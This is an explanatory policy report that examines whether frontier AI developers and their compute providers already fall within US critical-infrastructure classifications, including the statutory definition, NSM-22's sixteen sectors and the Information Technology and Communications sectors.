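# Are frontier AI developers already critical infrastructure under US law?

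## What is "critical infrastructure" in US law, and who decides what counts?

In United States law, critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital to the country that losing them would do it serious harm. Power grids, waterworks and payment networks are standard examples. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and since the late 1990s the federal government has run partnerships with them to protect it from attack, accident and natural disaster. The label helps determine whether several laws and programmes apply to a company, including a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

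Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, fit awkwardly into this scheme. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group ARI, gives examples of national dependence on AI that range from drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration to fraud detection in banks and targeting in US military operations in Iran. Some of these uses predate today's frontier models; banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for over a decade. ARI complains that despite this dependence, AI "lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure".

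Whether frontier AI developers already count as critical infrastructure, or need to be recognized as such, depends on the classification. People often confuse four classifications: a definition in statute, sixteen sectors, a set of National Critical Functions, and a confidential list known as the Section 9 list.

### The definition in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)

Congress defined "critical infrastructure" in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that losing them through "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact". The impact can be on security, on the nation's economic security, on public health or safety nationally, or on "any combination" of these. Many later statutes and presidential directives use this definition.

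Congress did not define "systems" or "assets", but President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, defines both for its own purposes. An asset is a person, structure, facility, information, material, equipment, network or process that enables an organisation's services, functions or capabilities. A system is a combination of such things, integrated or interconnected for a specific purpose. On that reading, a data centre is an asset, and so are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. The service that takes customers' requests and returns a model's answers is a system. The memorandum's definitions do not bind a court reading the statute, but the statute's phrase "whether physical or virtual" supports the same reading, since it rules out the objection that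 software and data are not infrastructure.

The harder words to apply are "so vital" and "debilitating", for which Congress set no numerical threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the definition as "asset-centric and consequence oriented". Applying it means asking what would happen to the country if a particular system or asset were lost. The answer depends a good deal on whether there are substitutes. If customers of one AI model could switch to a rival's within a day, losing the first model might be a disaster for its developer but only a nuisance for everyone else. The answer might be different if hospitals, banks and the armed forces had built their work around that model and could not switch.

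The phrase "incapacity or destruction" limits the kinds of loss that count under the definition. A fire, sabotage or a long outage would qualify. Stealing a copy of a model's weights would not, because the original keeps running. Nor would using a working model to break into computers, because that doesn't incapacitate or destroy the model. Much of what people fear from frontier AI therefore has no bearing on whether a model meets the definition, though it may affect how well a developer should protect a model that does.

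The last element is the kind of harm. The statute uses the term "security", while the opening of NSM-22 uses the arguably narrower "national security", although Biden cites the statute as the source of his definition. The phrase "any combination" allows smaller harms to add up, so an outage with moderate effects on both the economy and public health could pass the test even if neither effect would alone.

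The statutory definition applies to things a company owns or operates, not to the company itself. For example, a transmission line may be critical infrastructure, but the electric utility that owns it is not. Likewise, OpenAI as a corporation cannot meet the definition, though something it owns or operates could. That would not make the rest of the company's property critical.

### Who applies the definition

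No official decides, for all purposes, what meets the definition. Whoever applies a particular law decides for that law, often under a slightly different wording of the definition. The Congressional Research Service gives several examples. Judges applying the federal sentencing guidelines decide whether a computer crime interfered with critical infrastructure. The Secretary of Energy decides what counts as critical electric infrastructure during a declared grid emergency. In March 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidelines on which workers were critical. Congress had created CISA within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018 to coordinate infrastructure protection. The guidelines were advisory, but some states wrote them into their exemptions from pandemic closures, and state and local authorities ended up judging companies' claims to qualify.

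The Department of Homeland Security has also tried to inventory individual assets. Its National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. San Francisco had listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations one by one. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. From 2009, the department judged nominations for that list against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security. The list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

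Those thresholds are the closest the government has come to measuring "debilitating", but they applied to only one programme and did not amend the statute. CISA itself told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the results were of little use.

### Four classifications

| Classification | What it sorts | Who decides | Is the result public? | Does a company hear of it? |
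|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition | Systems and assets | Whoever applies the law in question | The wording is; no complete public list exists | Not as a rule |
| Sixteen sectors | Broad areas of the economy and government | The president, on the advice of the Secretary of Homeland Security | The names of the sectors are; their members are not | No; companies judge for themselves |
| National Critical Functions | Things that government and business do | CISA | Yes | No; the list names no companies |
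| Section 9 list | Infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Yes, in confidence |

CISA published its 55 National Critical Functions in 2019. A function qualifies if its disruption, corruption or dysfunction would have a debilitating effect on the same national interests that the statute protects. CISA deliberately changed the statute's wording so that it could study how groups of organisations keep a service going, instead of grading individual sites. "Corruption" and "dysfunction" also cover systems that keep running but give wrong results, which the statute's "incapacity or destruction" covers less easily. The functions have a weaker footing in presidential policy than the sectors do. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024)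 that Biden left them out of NSM-22.

Section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (White House, 2013), directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to draw up the Section 9 list, review it each year, and confidentially notify the owners and operators of the infrastructure on it. The Secretary must also give them the basis for the decision and a way to request reconsideration. Only this one of the four classifications comes with a notice to the company.

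In NSM-22, Biden added a related list of systemically important entities, which CISA compiles but does not publish. These are organisations that own, operate or otherwise control infrastructure whose failure could have national and cascading effects. Under NSM-22, this list also satisfies the requirement for a Section 9 list. Biden did not create a separate procedure for notifying listed companies, so a company's right to be told it is listed still comes from the 2013 order.

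AI lacks recognition, as ARI complains, in the sense that it has no sector of its own. But the statutory definition doesn't require recognition, so a data centre or model that meets it is already critical infrastructure, whether or not an official has recognised it as such.

### How presidents set the sectors

Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) in February 2013, on the same day as Executive Order 13636. PPD-21 organised the federal government's work on infrastructure by sector, with a lead agency for each. Biden rescinded it and replaced it with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on 30 April 2024. He kept the number of sectors at sixteen, although a Department of Homeland Security report to Congress had raised the possibility of adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy.

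Each sector has a Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal department that serves as the government's day-to-day contact with the sector's companies and leads work on its risks. Under NSM-22 the Department of Homeland Security has this role alone for eight sectors:

- Chemical
- Commercial Facilities
- Communications
- Critical Manufacturing
- Dams
- Emergency Services
- Information Technology
- Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste

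The Department of Homeland Security shares Government Services and Facilities with the General Services Administration, and Transportation Systems with the Department of Transportation. Other agencies lead the remaining six sectors: Defense Industrial Base (Department of Defense), Energy (Department of Energy), Financial Services (Treasury), Food and Agriculture (Agriculture and Health and Human Services, jointly), Healthcare and Public Health (Health and Human Services), and Water and Wastewater Systems (Environmental Protection Agency). No sector has AI or data centres in its name, but Information Technology is the obvious candidate for AI developers.

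Biden defined a sector as a group of "assets, systems, networks, entities, or organizations" that perform or support a shared function serving national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The statutory definition of critical infrastructure covers only systems and assets. A company can therefore belong to a sector without owning anything whose loss would debilitate the country. For example, a small software firm might be in the Information Technology Sector under Biden's definition without coming close to meeting the statutory one.

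The executive branch can change the list of sectors without an act of Congress. Under NSM-22, the Secretary of Homeland Security periodically evaluates whether the sectors need changes, approves changes, and makes recommendations to the president. That wording leaves some doubt about whether the Secretary could add a sector alone. In practice, the list has appeared in presidential directives, and ARI addresses its call for an AI sector to the president.

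### Whether NSM-22 still stands

On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. He gave his national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. He also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes to the government's overlapping sets of "functions", including the National Critical Functions. The policies under review remain in force until the president acts on the review.

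NSM-22 does not appear to have been rescinded since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated it as current and noted that the policy documents Trump had asked for were not yet available. The White House published one of them, the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), in June, about a year after its deadline. The strategy does not mention NSM-22, but it sets out a plan to simplify governance across the infrastructure sectors by cutting redundant advisory bodies, clarifying roles and revising risk assessment requirements. Replacing NSM-22 would be a natural way to do that.

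Also in June, Trump rescinded two older directives on the security of government systems by name in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The administration is evidently willing to withdraw a predecessor's memorandum publicly, so the lack of any such announcement about NSM-22 is slightly stronger evidence that it has not been rescinded.

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that CISA's new strategy, CISA 2030, released on 26 October 2026, still relies on the Sector Risk Management Agencies. Biden wanted agencies to prepare for all threats and all hazards, but MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA now intends to give such approaches lower priority and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage.

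NSM-22, including its list of sixteen sectors, was probably still in force in December 2026. There is no known rescission, and agencies have acted as if it remains in force. However, no primary text from the second half of 2026 confirms this, and presidents do not publish every national security memorandum. A rescission would not affect the statutory definition or the order behind the Section 9 list. It would remove the current legal basis for the sectors, and Trump would have to provide another if he wanted to keep them.

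### No register, and no way to join

There appears to be no public register of the companies in each sector, and no procedure for applying to join one. The Congressional Research Service describes the partnerships as being between the government and "self-identified owner-operators". Under CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents, companies would likewise identify for themselves the sector closest to their line of business.

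Companies can find it hard to determine for themselves whether the rule covers them. CISA estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 entities. *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, a Mondaq commentary for companies preparing for the rule, warns of inconsistent sector definitions and overlapping boundaries. Some sectors include organisations "involved with" a function, while others include only those that own or operate infrastructure. A company that wrongly decides it is outside every sector could face penalties for failing to report an incident.

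The government has published the membership of councils. Each sector has had a government coordinating council, chaired by the lead agency, and a sector coordinating council of companies and trade associations, which the charter from CISA (2023) describes as "self-organized, self-run, and self-governed". From 2006 both met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. A Department of Homeland Security notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), named the institutions that sat on it. A seat on a council shows that a company takes part in the partnership, but thousands of companies in a sector never take one, so an AI developer's absence from the membership list would be very weak evidence that it is outside the sector.

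The Department of Homeland Security abolished the umbrella body in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, was established in July 2026 and is managed by CISA. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a framework with four types of council. CyberScoop reports that one type follows the federal sectors, that the others deal with cross-sector threats, particular industries and regions, and that CISA appoints the members. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that the founding notice leaves owners and operators unsure how CISA will choose members. AI developers might gain seats on the industry councils without having a sector of their own, but those seats would not make them part of a sector.

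### The developers and their computing power

The statutory definition applies to systems and assets, so it matters which company owns which of them. Training and running a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Compute providers are the companies that supply these data centres, either as buildings or as cloud services.

Google is both a developer and a compute provider. It trains its Gemini models in its own data centres and rents capacity to other companies. Anthropic has relied heavily on capacity from Amazon and Google. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud as it grew, later added other suppliers, and has joined with partners to build new sites. xAI built its own large data centre in Memphis. Amazon and Microsoft, best known in this market for renting out capacity, also train their own models.

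ARI draws a similar line inside its proposed AI sector, between the "brains" (models, weights and specialised software) and the "brawn" (data centres and the hardware in them). Suppose Anthropic ran its models in a data centre rented from Amazon, which owned the building and the machines. If losing that data centre would debilitate the economy, Amazon would own that piece of critical infrastructure. Anthropic would still own the weights and operate the service that ran there, but the weights and the service would each have to meet the definition separately.

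A developer that rents its data centres may still fall under the other classifications. Biden's category of systemically important entities covers organisations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" critical infrastructure, and a developer can operate a system that runs entirely on another company's machines. Sectors group organisations by the function they provide, so owning a data centre does not determine which sector a developer is in.

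## Do frontier AI developers belong to the Information Technology Sector?

Frontier AI developers probably belong to the Information Technology Sector, at least going by the wording of the documents that describe it. The sector includes companies that provide software and internet services, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do. A company doesn't need to be large or important to belong, so saying that a developer is in the sector is a much weaker claim than saying that it owns critical infrastructure. In practice, though, the government has tended to treat AI developers as suppliers to critical infrastructure, and former officials who expect developers to gain critical infrastructure status describe this as a future change.

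The *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan* (2016) is the fullest official description of the sector. It describes what the sector contains and how the sector and its lead agency manage its risks. The Department of Homeland Security wrote it with the sector's two coordinating councils, one of companies and one of government bodies. They meant it to guide voluntary cooperation, so it isn't a regulation and wouldn't bind a court deciding where the sector ends.

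The plan is also old. It was expected to be updated every four years, but no 2020 or 2024 edition seems to have appeared. In May 2025, CISA's web page *Information Technology Sector* still offered the 2016 edition.

### What the sector contains

A list of dams describes most of what matters in the Dams Sector. A list of buildings would miss most of what matters in information technology, so the authors of the 2016 plan called it a "functions-based" sector, made up of virtual systems and networks as well as physical assets. What places a company in the sector is the work it does. The two councils agreed on six critical functions:

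1. IT products and services
2. Incident management
3. Domain name resolution
4. Identity management and related trust services
5. Content, information and communications services delivered over the internet
6. Internet routing, access and connections

Domain name resolution turns a web address into the numerical address that computers use. Identity management and trust services let one party on a network confirm who the other is, for example by checking a website's digital certificate. Incident management means detecting and responding to attacks and failures.

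The word "critical" applies to each function as a whole, not to every company that helps carry it out. The source counts small and medium businesses as part of the sector, as well as multinationals.

The councils took the six functions from a 2009 risk assessment, thirteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2016 they had added a list of technology trends changing the sector, including cloud computing, smartphones and "Big Data". AI isn't on the list, so the councils neither included AI developers nor deliberately left them out. Anyone asking the question today has to apply general words that were written without AI developers in mind.

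The list of six may no longer be complete. CISA's *Introduction to the Information Technology Sector Risk Management Agency*, an undated fact sheet, mentions eight critical functions without naming them and refers readers to the 2016 plan for more information. Two more functions could only strengthen the case that developers belong to the sector, unless CISA also narrowed the original six, and nothing in the fact sheet suggests it did.

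The companies' council has its own, newer definition. IT SCC's *Operating Charter of the Information Technology Sector Coordinating Council* (2023) defines the sector as "including but not limited to" twelve kinds of organisation, among them software companies, IT services providers and cloud service providers. The last two don't appear in the 2016 plan's list of the kinds of company on the council. The charter includes "software companies" without specifying what their software must do. The government doesn't have to accept this definition, because the charter only governs who may join a private council, but it shows how the industry understood its sector a year after ChatGPT's release.

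### Testing a developer's activities against the functions

Most frontier developers do at least five things that might place them in the sector. The table gives the closest function for each.

| Activity | Closest function | Fit with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | IT products and services, as research and development | Good if the model goes into a product, doubtful if it never does |
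| Holding a model's weights | None on its own | Doubtful, because weights are an asset and the functions are activities |
| Selling access through an interface for programmers | IT products and services | Good |
| Running a chat service | Internet-based content, information and communications services | Good, though the authors had older services in mind |
| Supplying a coding agent | IT products and services | Good |

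Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request to the model over the internet and receives the model's answer. A bank, for example, might use an API to summarise loan documents inside its own systems. Many companies now buy accounting and email software in the same way, as a service that runs on remote computers. CISA's 2016 plan describes the sector's companies as providing "IT hardware, software, systems, and services", and counts operations among those services. A reading of those words that covers hosted accounting software would probably also cover a hosted model.

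**Supplying a coding agent.** A coding agent is a program that uses a model to write, test and change software with limited human help. The plan lists development, integration and testing among IT services, and a coding agent does some of each. It also resembles products already in the sector. GitLab, which sells tools for building software, was on the companies' council in 2025.

Coding agents also expose frontier AI developers to a danger that the sector's members had already identified. The plan describes an attack in which someone tampers with a supply chain so that a company distributes an untrustworthy product, and it rates the consequences as high and the likelihood as low. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that software developers now use large language models to generate much of their code. An attacker who corrupted a popular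 coding agent could therefore put flaws into the products of many other companies in the sector.

**Running a chat service.** ChatGPT and Claude give people information over the internet, so they fit the words "internet-based content, information, and communications services" quite naturally. But those words may have been meant more narrowly. The danger that the 2009 risk assessment considered for this function was an accidental failure of internet content services that caused a large loss of online commerce, and it rated the likelihood as negligible. The function was evidently written with online shops, web portals and email in mind. Still, people use chat services for much of what they used to do with search engines, and the wording doesn't limit the function to services that existed in 2009. A chat service is also an IT service in the ordinary sense, so it would probably fall under the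 first function even if it didn't fit this one.

**Training a model.** Training doesn't by itself provide anything to anyone, but the functions in the plan include every stage of making an IT product or service, from research and development through manufacturing to maintenance. CISA repeated this in its later fact sheet. If Anthropic trains a model to sell access to it, the training is part of providing the product, just as chip design is part of providing chips.

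That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that its developer never intends to offer to anyone. A laboratory that trained models only to study them would be doing research, but not toward an IT product. The same might be true of a large experimental training run at a company that also sells products, but its other work would still place the company in the sector.

A company doesn't enter the sector merely by storing model weights, because possession isn't a function. A developer that publishes its weights for download is distributing software, or something very close to it. If a developer instead keeps its weights private and runs a service on them, they are among the virtual assets that make the service possible. In either case, the weights come into the sector along with the business that uses them. The plan's supply-chain scenario is about tampering with a product and doesn't mention copying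 one, which matters to anyone who hopes that sector membership would lead to better protection of weights against theft.

Of the remaining four functions, developers come closest to providing incident management. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with cyber defence, announced a pilot with OpenAI to explore how AI could improve those governments' defences and response to threats. But a company that supplies a tool to defenders isn't necessarily managing incidents, and a pilot is weak evidence of an established function.

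Domain names, internet routing and identity services have little to do with building AI models, but they are relevant to Google, which runs large networks, domain name services and a widely used login system. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be in the Information Technology Sector even if they had never trained a model. It is less certain whether the sector includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI.

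### A narrower reading of the functions

A sentence after the list of functions could support excluding OpenAI and Anthropic from the sector. The 2016 plan states that the functions "are required to maintain or reconstitute networks", such as the internet and local networks, and their associated services. On this reading, an IT product counts only if networks need it to run or recover. Routers and domain name servers would qualify, but a chatbot would not, because the internet worked before chatbots existed.

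This reading is somewhat persuasive. Five of the six functions are plainly about running networks, managing failures on them or delivering services over them, and a reader could take the other five as limiting the first. The reading also gives more meaning to the word "critical", because without some limit, "provide IT products and services" covers video games.

But the councils that agreed on the functions don't seem to have understood them so narrowly. According to the 2016 plan's appendix, the companies' council then included Adobe, best known for design and document software, and the online marketplace eBay. Neither company's main products are needed to keep a network running. The 2023 charter also lists software companies without requiring that networks depend on their software. And the phrase "associated services" may be broad enough to cover most things that run over a network, including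 an AI model that answers requests over the internet.

A second possible limit is the plan's description of the sector as providing "high-assurance" products and services. Assurance here means justified confidence that a product will work as intended and withstand attack. Frontier models make mistakes that their developers can't fully predict, so they might fail a strict test of assurance, but much ordinary commercial software would fail it too. The plan describes assurance as essential to achieving the sector's vision, which suggests that assurance was meant as a goal for members rather than a condition of entry.

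The broader reading is therefore better supported, though not certain. It would put OpenAI and Anthropic in the sector because of what they sell. How much this matters depends on the law in question. For example, CISA's proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents has its own tests, which a company would have to apply.

### Seats on the sector's council

In May 2025, CISA's *Information Technology Sector* listed Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Apple among the members of the companies' council. It also listed two companies whose business is AI: HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, and SambaNova, which makes chips and systems for running them. It didn't list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Google.

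This is only weak evidence that frontier developers are outside the sector, because Nvidia was also missing from the list. Nvidia designs the chips in most large AI data centres, and the charter names hardware manufacturers as part of the sector, so hardly anyone would argue that Nvidia falls outside it. Google was on the council in 2016. By 2025 it was no longer listed under its own name, but the list included Mandiant, a security company that Google bought in 2022, and the charter doesn't allow a company and its subsidiary to be members at the same time.

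A company must apply to join the council. Under the charter, an applicant must have significant business in one of the listed categories and be incorporated in the United States. The council's executive committee considers the applicant's commitment to security and ability to maintain trusted relationships, and then the existing members vote. A developer may be absent because it never applied, saw little benefit, or preferred to leave the work to a trade association.

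Some developers have that kind of indirect representation. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, has a seat on the sector's council. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among ITI's members. The same article reports that Anthropic had broken with ITI over chip policy in September 2026. ITI's seat doesn't make each of its members part of the sector, but it does mean that OpenAI's and Google's interests could be represented in the council's discussions.

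CISA's published lists are also old. A second one, CISA's *Information Technology Sector Coordination Council*, was still online in September 2025 and also lacks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But it includes FireEye, which renamed itself Mandiant in 2021, so the list probably dates largely from before the boom in AI products. Both lists describe a council formed under the advisory system that the Department of Homeland Security abolished in March 2025, so they can't show who has a seat under that system's successor, ANCHOR-CI.

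Developers also have other ways of working with the government. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, runs an AI consortium whose listed members include OpenAI and Meta. A company that can deal directly with the officials who work on AI may have less reason to join a council of more than a hundred companies that covers all of information technology.

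### IT-ISAC and the planned centre for AI

Companies in a sector often exchange warnings about cyber threats through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, dates from 2000. Membership is voluntary and open only to private organisations. IT-ISAC reviews every application and charges members at least $3,000 a year.

It isn't clear whether any frontier developer whose main business is AI is a member of the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC). None is among the top-tier members that IT-ISAC identifies by name, which include IBM, Intel and AT&T, but there appears to be no complete public list of the two lower tiers. Membership would be poor evidence of belonging to the Information Technology Sector anyway, since the top tier also includes Cargill and Bunge, whose main business is agriculture.

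IT-ISAC's special interest groups, which cover AI, critical software services, data centres and semiconductors, give a little more evidence of where AI fits. The AI group is aimed at companies that want to protect themselves from AI threats or are integrating AI into their work, so it serves AI users at least as much as AI developers.

The Trump administration wants a separate centre for AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across the infrastructure sectors. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, discussed the centre at an ITI event on 3 February 2026, according to CyberScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he said a draft memo on the centre was going through the agencies, but gave no date for its creation. He also said the government wanted to get it right so that the industry wouldn't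 feel the need to set up its own parallel group.

The AI-ISAC would be the first such centre dedicated to a technology instead of a sector, which Cybersecurity Dive took as a sign that the government regards AI security as an issue for all sectors. A separate centre is also some evidence that officials don't see AI developers as ordinary members of the Information Technology Sector, since they could otherwise have sent them to IT-ISAC. It is weaker evidence that developers are outside that sector, because banks, hospitals and power companies also need warnings about attacks on AI systems, and a centre that served them all could include developers who were already in the Information Technology Sector.

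### The 2024 framework for AI in critical infrastructure

The clearest official document to set AI developers apart from critical infrastructure came from the Department of Homeland Security in November 2024. It was called the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, the department proposed voluntary responsibilities for the use of AI in the sixteen sectors and divided them among five groups:

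- cloud and compute infrastructure providers
- AI developers
- critical infrastructure owners and operators
- civil society
- the public sector

The definition of a developer was broad, covering organisations that "develop, train, and/or enable access to AI models or applications", as quoted in *Setting the Standard*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. This would include a frontier developer at every stage from training a model to selling access to it. Rinko's *Homeland Security Unveils Groundbreaking AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers, and air traffic control as an example of what critical infrastructure owners and operators run.

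This appears to place OpenAI outside critical infrastructure, but the department's groups more plausibly sort organisations by their part in putting AI to use. One company could then be in several groups at once, as Google would be. The department was thinking of developers mainly as suppliers, whose models a power company or hospital might use. It also put cloud providers in a group of their own, although Amazon Web Services was on the Information Technology Sector's council. If a separate group meant that a company was outside the sectors, cloud providers would be outside them too, which would contradict the council's charter.

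The framework therefore shows how the department viewed developers in 2024, but it doesn't settle which sector they are in, and it had no legal force. Rinko noted at the time that it was unclear whether the incoming Trump administration would keep it. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, an undated commentary from the second half of 2026, still recommends the framework as a guide for companies, but that isn't evidence that the department still uses it.

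### Andersen's view that AI is derived from critical infrastructure

By June 2026 Andersen was CISA's acting director, and he discussed the status of AI at a conference on airport security in Maryland. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that the things that go into AI and make it work "are probably critical", with communications infrastructure and data centres as his examples. He said AI itself was "generated and derived from" things that critical infrastructure supports and provides. GovCIO Media presents this as CISA's view, not only Andersen's.

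This is the most direct statement by a serving official, and it weighs against treating the developers as critical infrastructure. Taken literally, it would mean that a data centre running Claude might be critical infrastructure but Claude itself would not be, no matter how many hospitals and banks depended on it.

A weakness in this reasoning is that nearly everything in the Information Technology Sector depends on other infrastructure. An email service needs data centres, communications lines and electricity, yet the 2016 plan includes email providers in the sector. Andersen's own examples of systems that CISA might concentrate on included health care databases, which are software and data running on computers. If a database can be critical in its own right, it isn't obvious why a model couldn't be. The statutory definition covers virtual systems and assets, and it doesn't exclude those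 that depend on other infrastructure.

Andersen was explaining that CISA was moving toward protecting what he called the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm, and away from treating whole industries as critical. CISA's strategy of October 2026 takes the same approach. An agency with that aim has little reason to declare all of AI critical, and Andersen may have meant only that. His "probably" also suggests that he was answering informally, not stating a legal conclusion.

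Most importantly, Andersen was addressing whether AI is critical infrastructure, which depends on how much harm would follow from losing it. Membership in the Information Technology Sector depends instead on what a company does. Even if Andersen is right that no AI model is critical infrastructure today, OpenAI would still belong to the sector, because it is a software company and the sector includes software companies.

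### Former officials who expect developers to be covered

Two people who used to work on these questions in government told CyberScoop in August 2026 that they expect developers to be covered eventually. ARI published its call for a separate AI sector that month.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security for cyber, infrastructure, risk and resilience policy, thinks that at least frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology and telecommunications. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, believes that the government will eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, as critical infrastructure.

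Hayden and Kolasky both know the system well, and both spoke of designation as a future change. This suggests that not everyone in government already regards developers as covered. But a company can identify itself with an existing sector without being designated, so OpenAI could belong to the Information Technology Sector now and the government could still single it out by name later.

Hayden also said that ANCHOR-CI gives CISA's director authority to add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, the director could remove most of the doubt about whether a particular developer belongs to a sector without waiting for the president to create a new one. But CISA appoints the members of the ANCHOR-CI councils, so Hayden may have meant only a seat on a sector's council, which is narrower than legal membership of the sector. He gave no example of CISA adding an AI developer.

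Both men now work for companies with an interest in how the sectors operate. Hayden is a vice president at General Dynamics Information Technology and Kolasky is a senior vice president at Exiger, and both companies were on the sector's council in 2025. But neither man simply promoted a new sector. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead on AI security, and Kolasky warned that the existing sixteen sectors already work very differently.

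Andersen and the two former officials, Hayden and Kolasky, disagree less than they seem to. Andersen was describing what CISA treats as critical now, while the former officials were predicting what it will treat as critical later. None of them said that OpenAI or Anthropic falls outside the Information Technology Sector. The best evidence that both companies belong to it is still the wording of the sector's documents.

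### Defence contracts and the Defense Industrial Base

Developers that sell to the military might also belong to a second sector, the Defense Industrial Base, which covers companies that supply the armed forces with weapons and other military products and services. A company can belong to both sectors. The defence companies Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon were all on the information technology council in 2025. The case is strongest for a developer that adapts a model for a military task such as targeting, and weakest for one that sells the Pentagon the same chat service it sells to everyone else, since the armed forces also buy ordinary office software. This basis for membership could be unstable, as Anthropic's case shows. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026,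 and that ITI described this in a letter as a response to a procurement dispute. Anthropic sued, and ITI and three other trade associations filed a brief about the harm the designation was doing to the technology industry and to government contracting, according to TechNet, one of the four. A developer that lost its defence work in such a dispute would lose its main claim to be in the Defense Industrial Base, but it would keep its place in the Information Technology Sector, which rests on what it sells to everyone else.

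## Do the companies that supply computing power belong to an existing sector?

Most companies that supply computing power belong to an existing sector. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services belong to the Information Technology Sector, and some of their cables and network equipment probably belong to the Communications Sector as well. Companies that lease out data-centre space are harder to classify, because some of them supply little more than a secure building with power and cooling. If an AI developer owns its data centre, the data centre falls in whatever sector the developer belongs to. Renting computing power does not place a developer in its provider's sector.

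### What the Communications Sector covers

The fullest public description of the sector is the *Communications Sector-Specific Plan* (2015), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote with the sector's councils of companies and officials. It divides the sector into five segments: "broadcasting, cable, satellite, wireless, and wireline". The first four cover radio and television stations, cable systems, satellites that relay signals, and mobile phone and other radio networks.

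Of the communications sector's five segments, wireline matters most for data centres. It consists of copper, fibre and coaxial cable networks, including "private enterprise data and telephony networks" and the internet's core backbone, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between large networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) used the same five categories in 2021. An undated fact sheet, CISA's *Introduction to the Communications Sector Risk Management Agency*, also lists "the transport networks that support the Internet", which the wireline segment probably already covered.

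In April 2026 a House subcommittee received written statements on the communications and information technology sectors from four witnesses, including Visner (2026) and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. Montgomery wrote that CISA had given the GAO an updated plan for the communications sector in September 2025 but did not appear to have put it online. CISA may therefore have a more recent view of which sector data centres belong to that companies can't easily read.

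### Carrying data and processing it

In the 2015 plan, DHS describes communication as creating a link between a sender and a recipient to move information from one place to another. That is a reasonable guide to the limits of the Communications Sector. A fibre cable between two data centres moves information, so it fits the sector. A rented processor transforms information and a disk stores it, so both look like information technology. DHS drew roughly this line when it wrote that the Information Technology Sector depends on communications networks "for delivering and distributing applications and services".

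Internet exchange points are harder to place because they could belong to either of two sectors. These are sites, often inside data centres, where separate networks connect and exchange traffic. They fit the Communications Sector because they exist to move data. But DHS's 2016 plan for the Information Technology Sector includes internet routing and connection among that sector's functions, and lists better physical security at exchange points among the protective measures under way.

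This overlap seems deliberate. CISA describes the Information Technology Sector as providing the internet "in collaboration with the Communications Sector", and in 2016 the information technology companies' council had places for backbone providers and for communications companies that saw themselves as having an IT role. The 2015 plan doesn't draw a strict boundary either. It treats domain name equipment in data centres as part of communications networks, but lists domain name resolution as a service that the Communications Sector gets from the Information Technology Sector.

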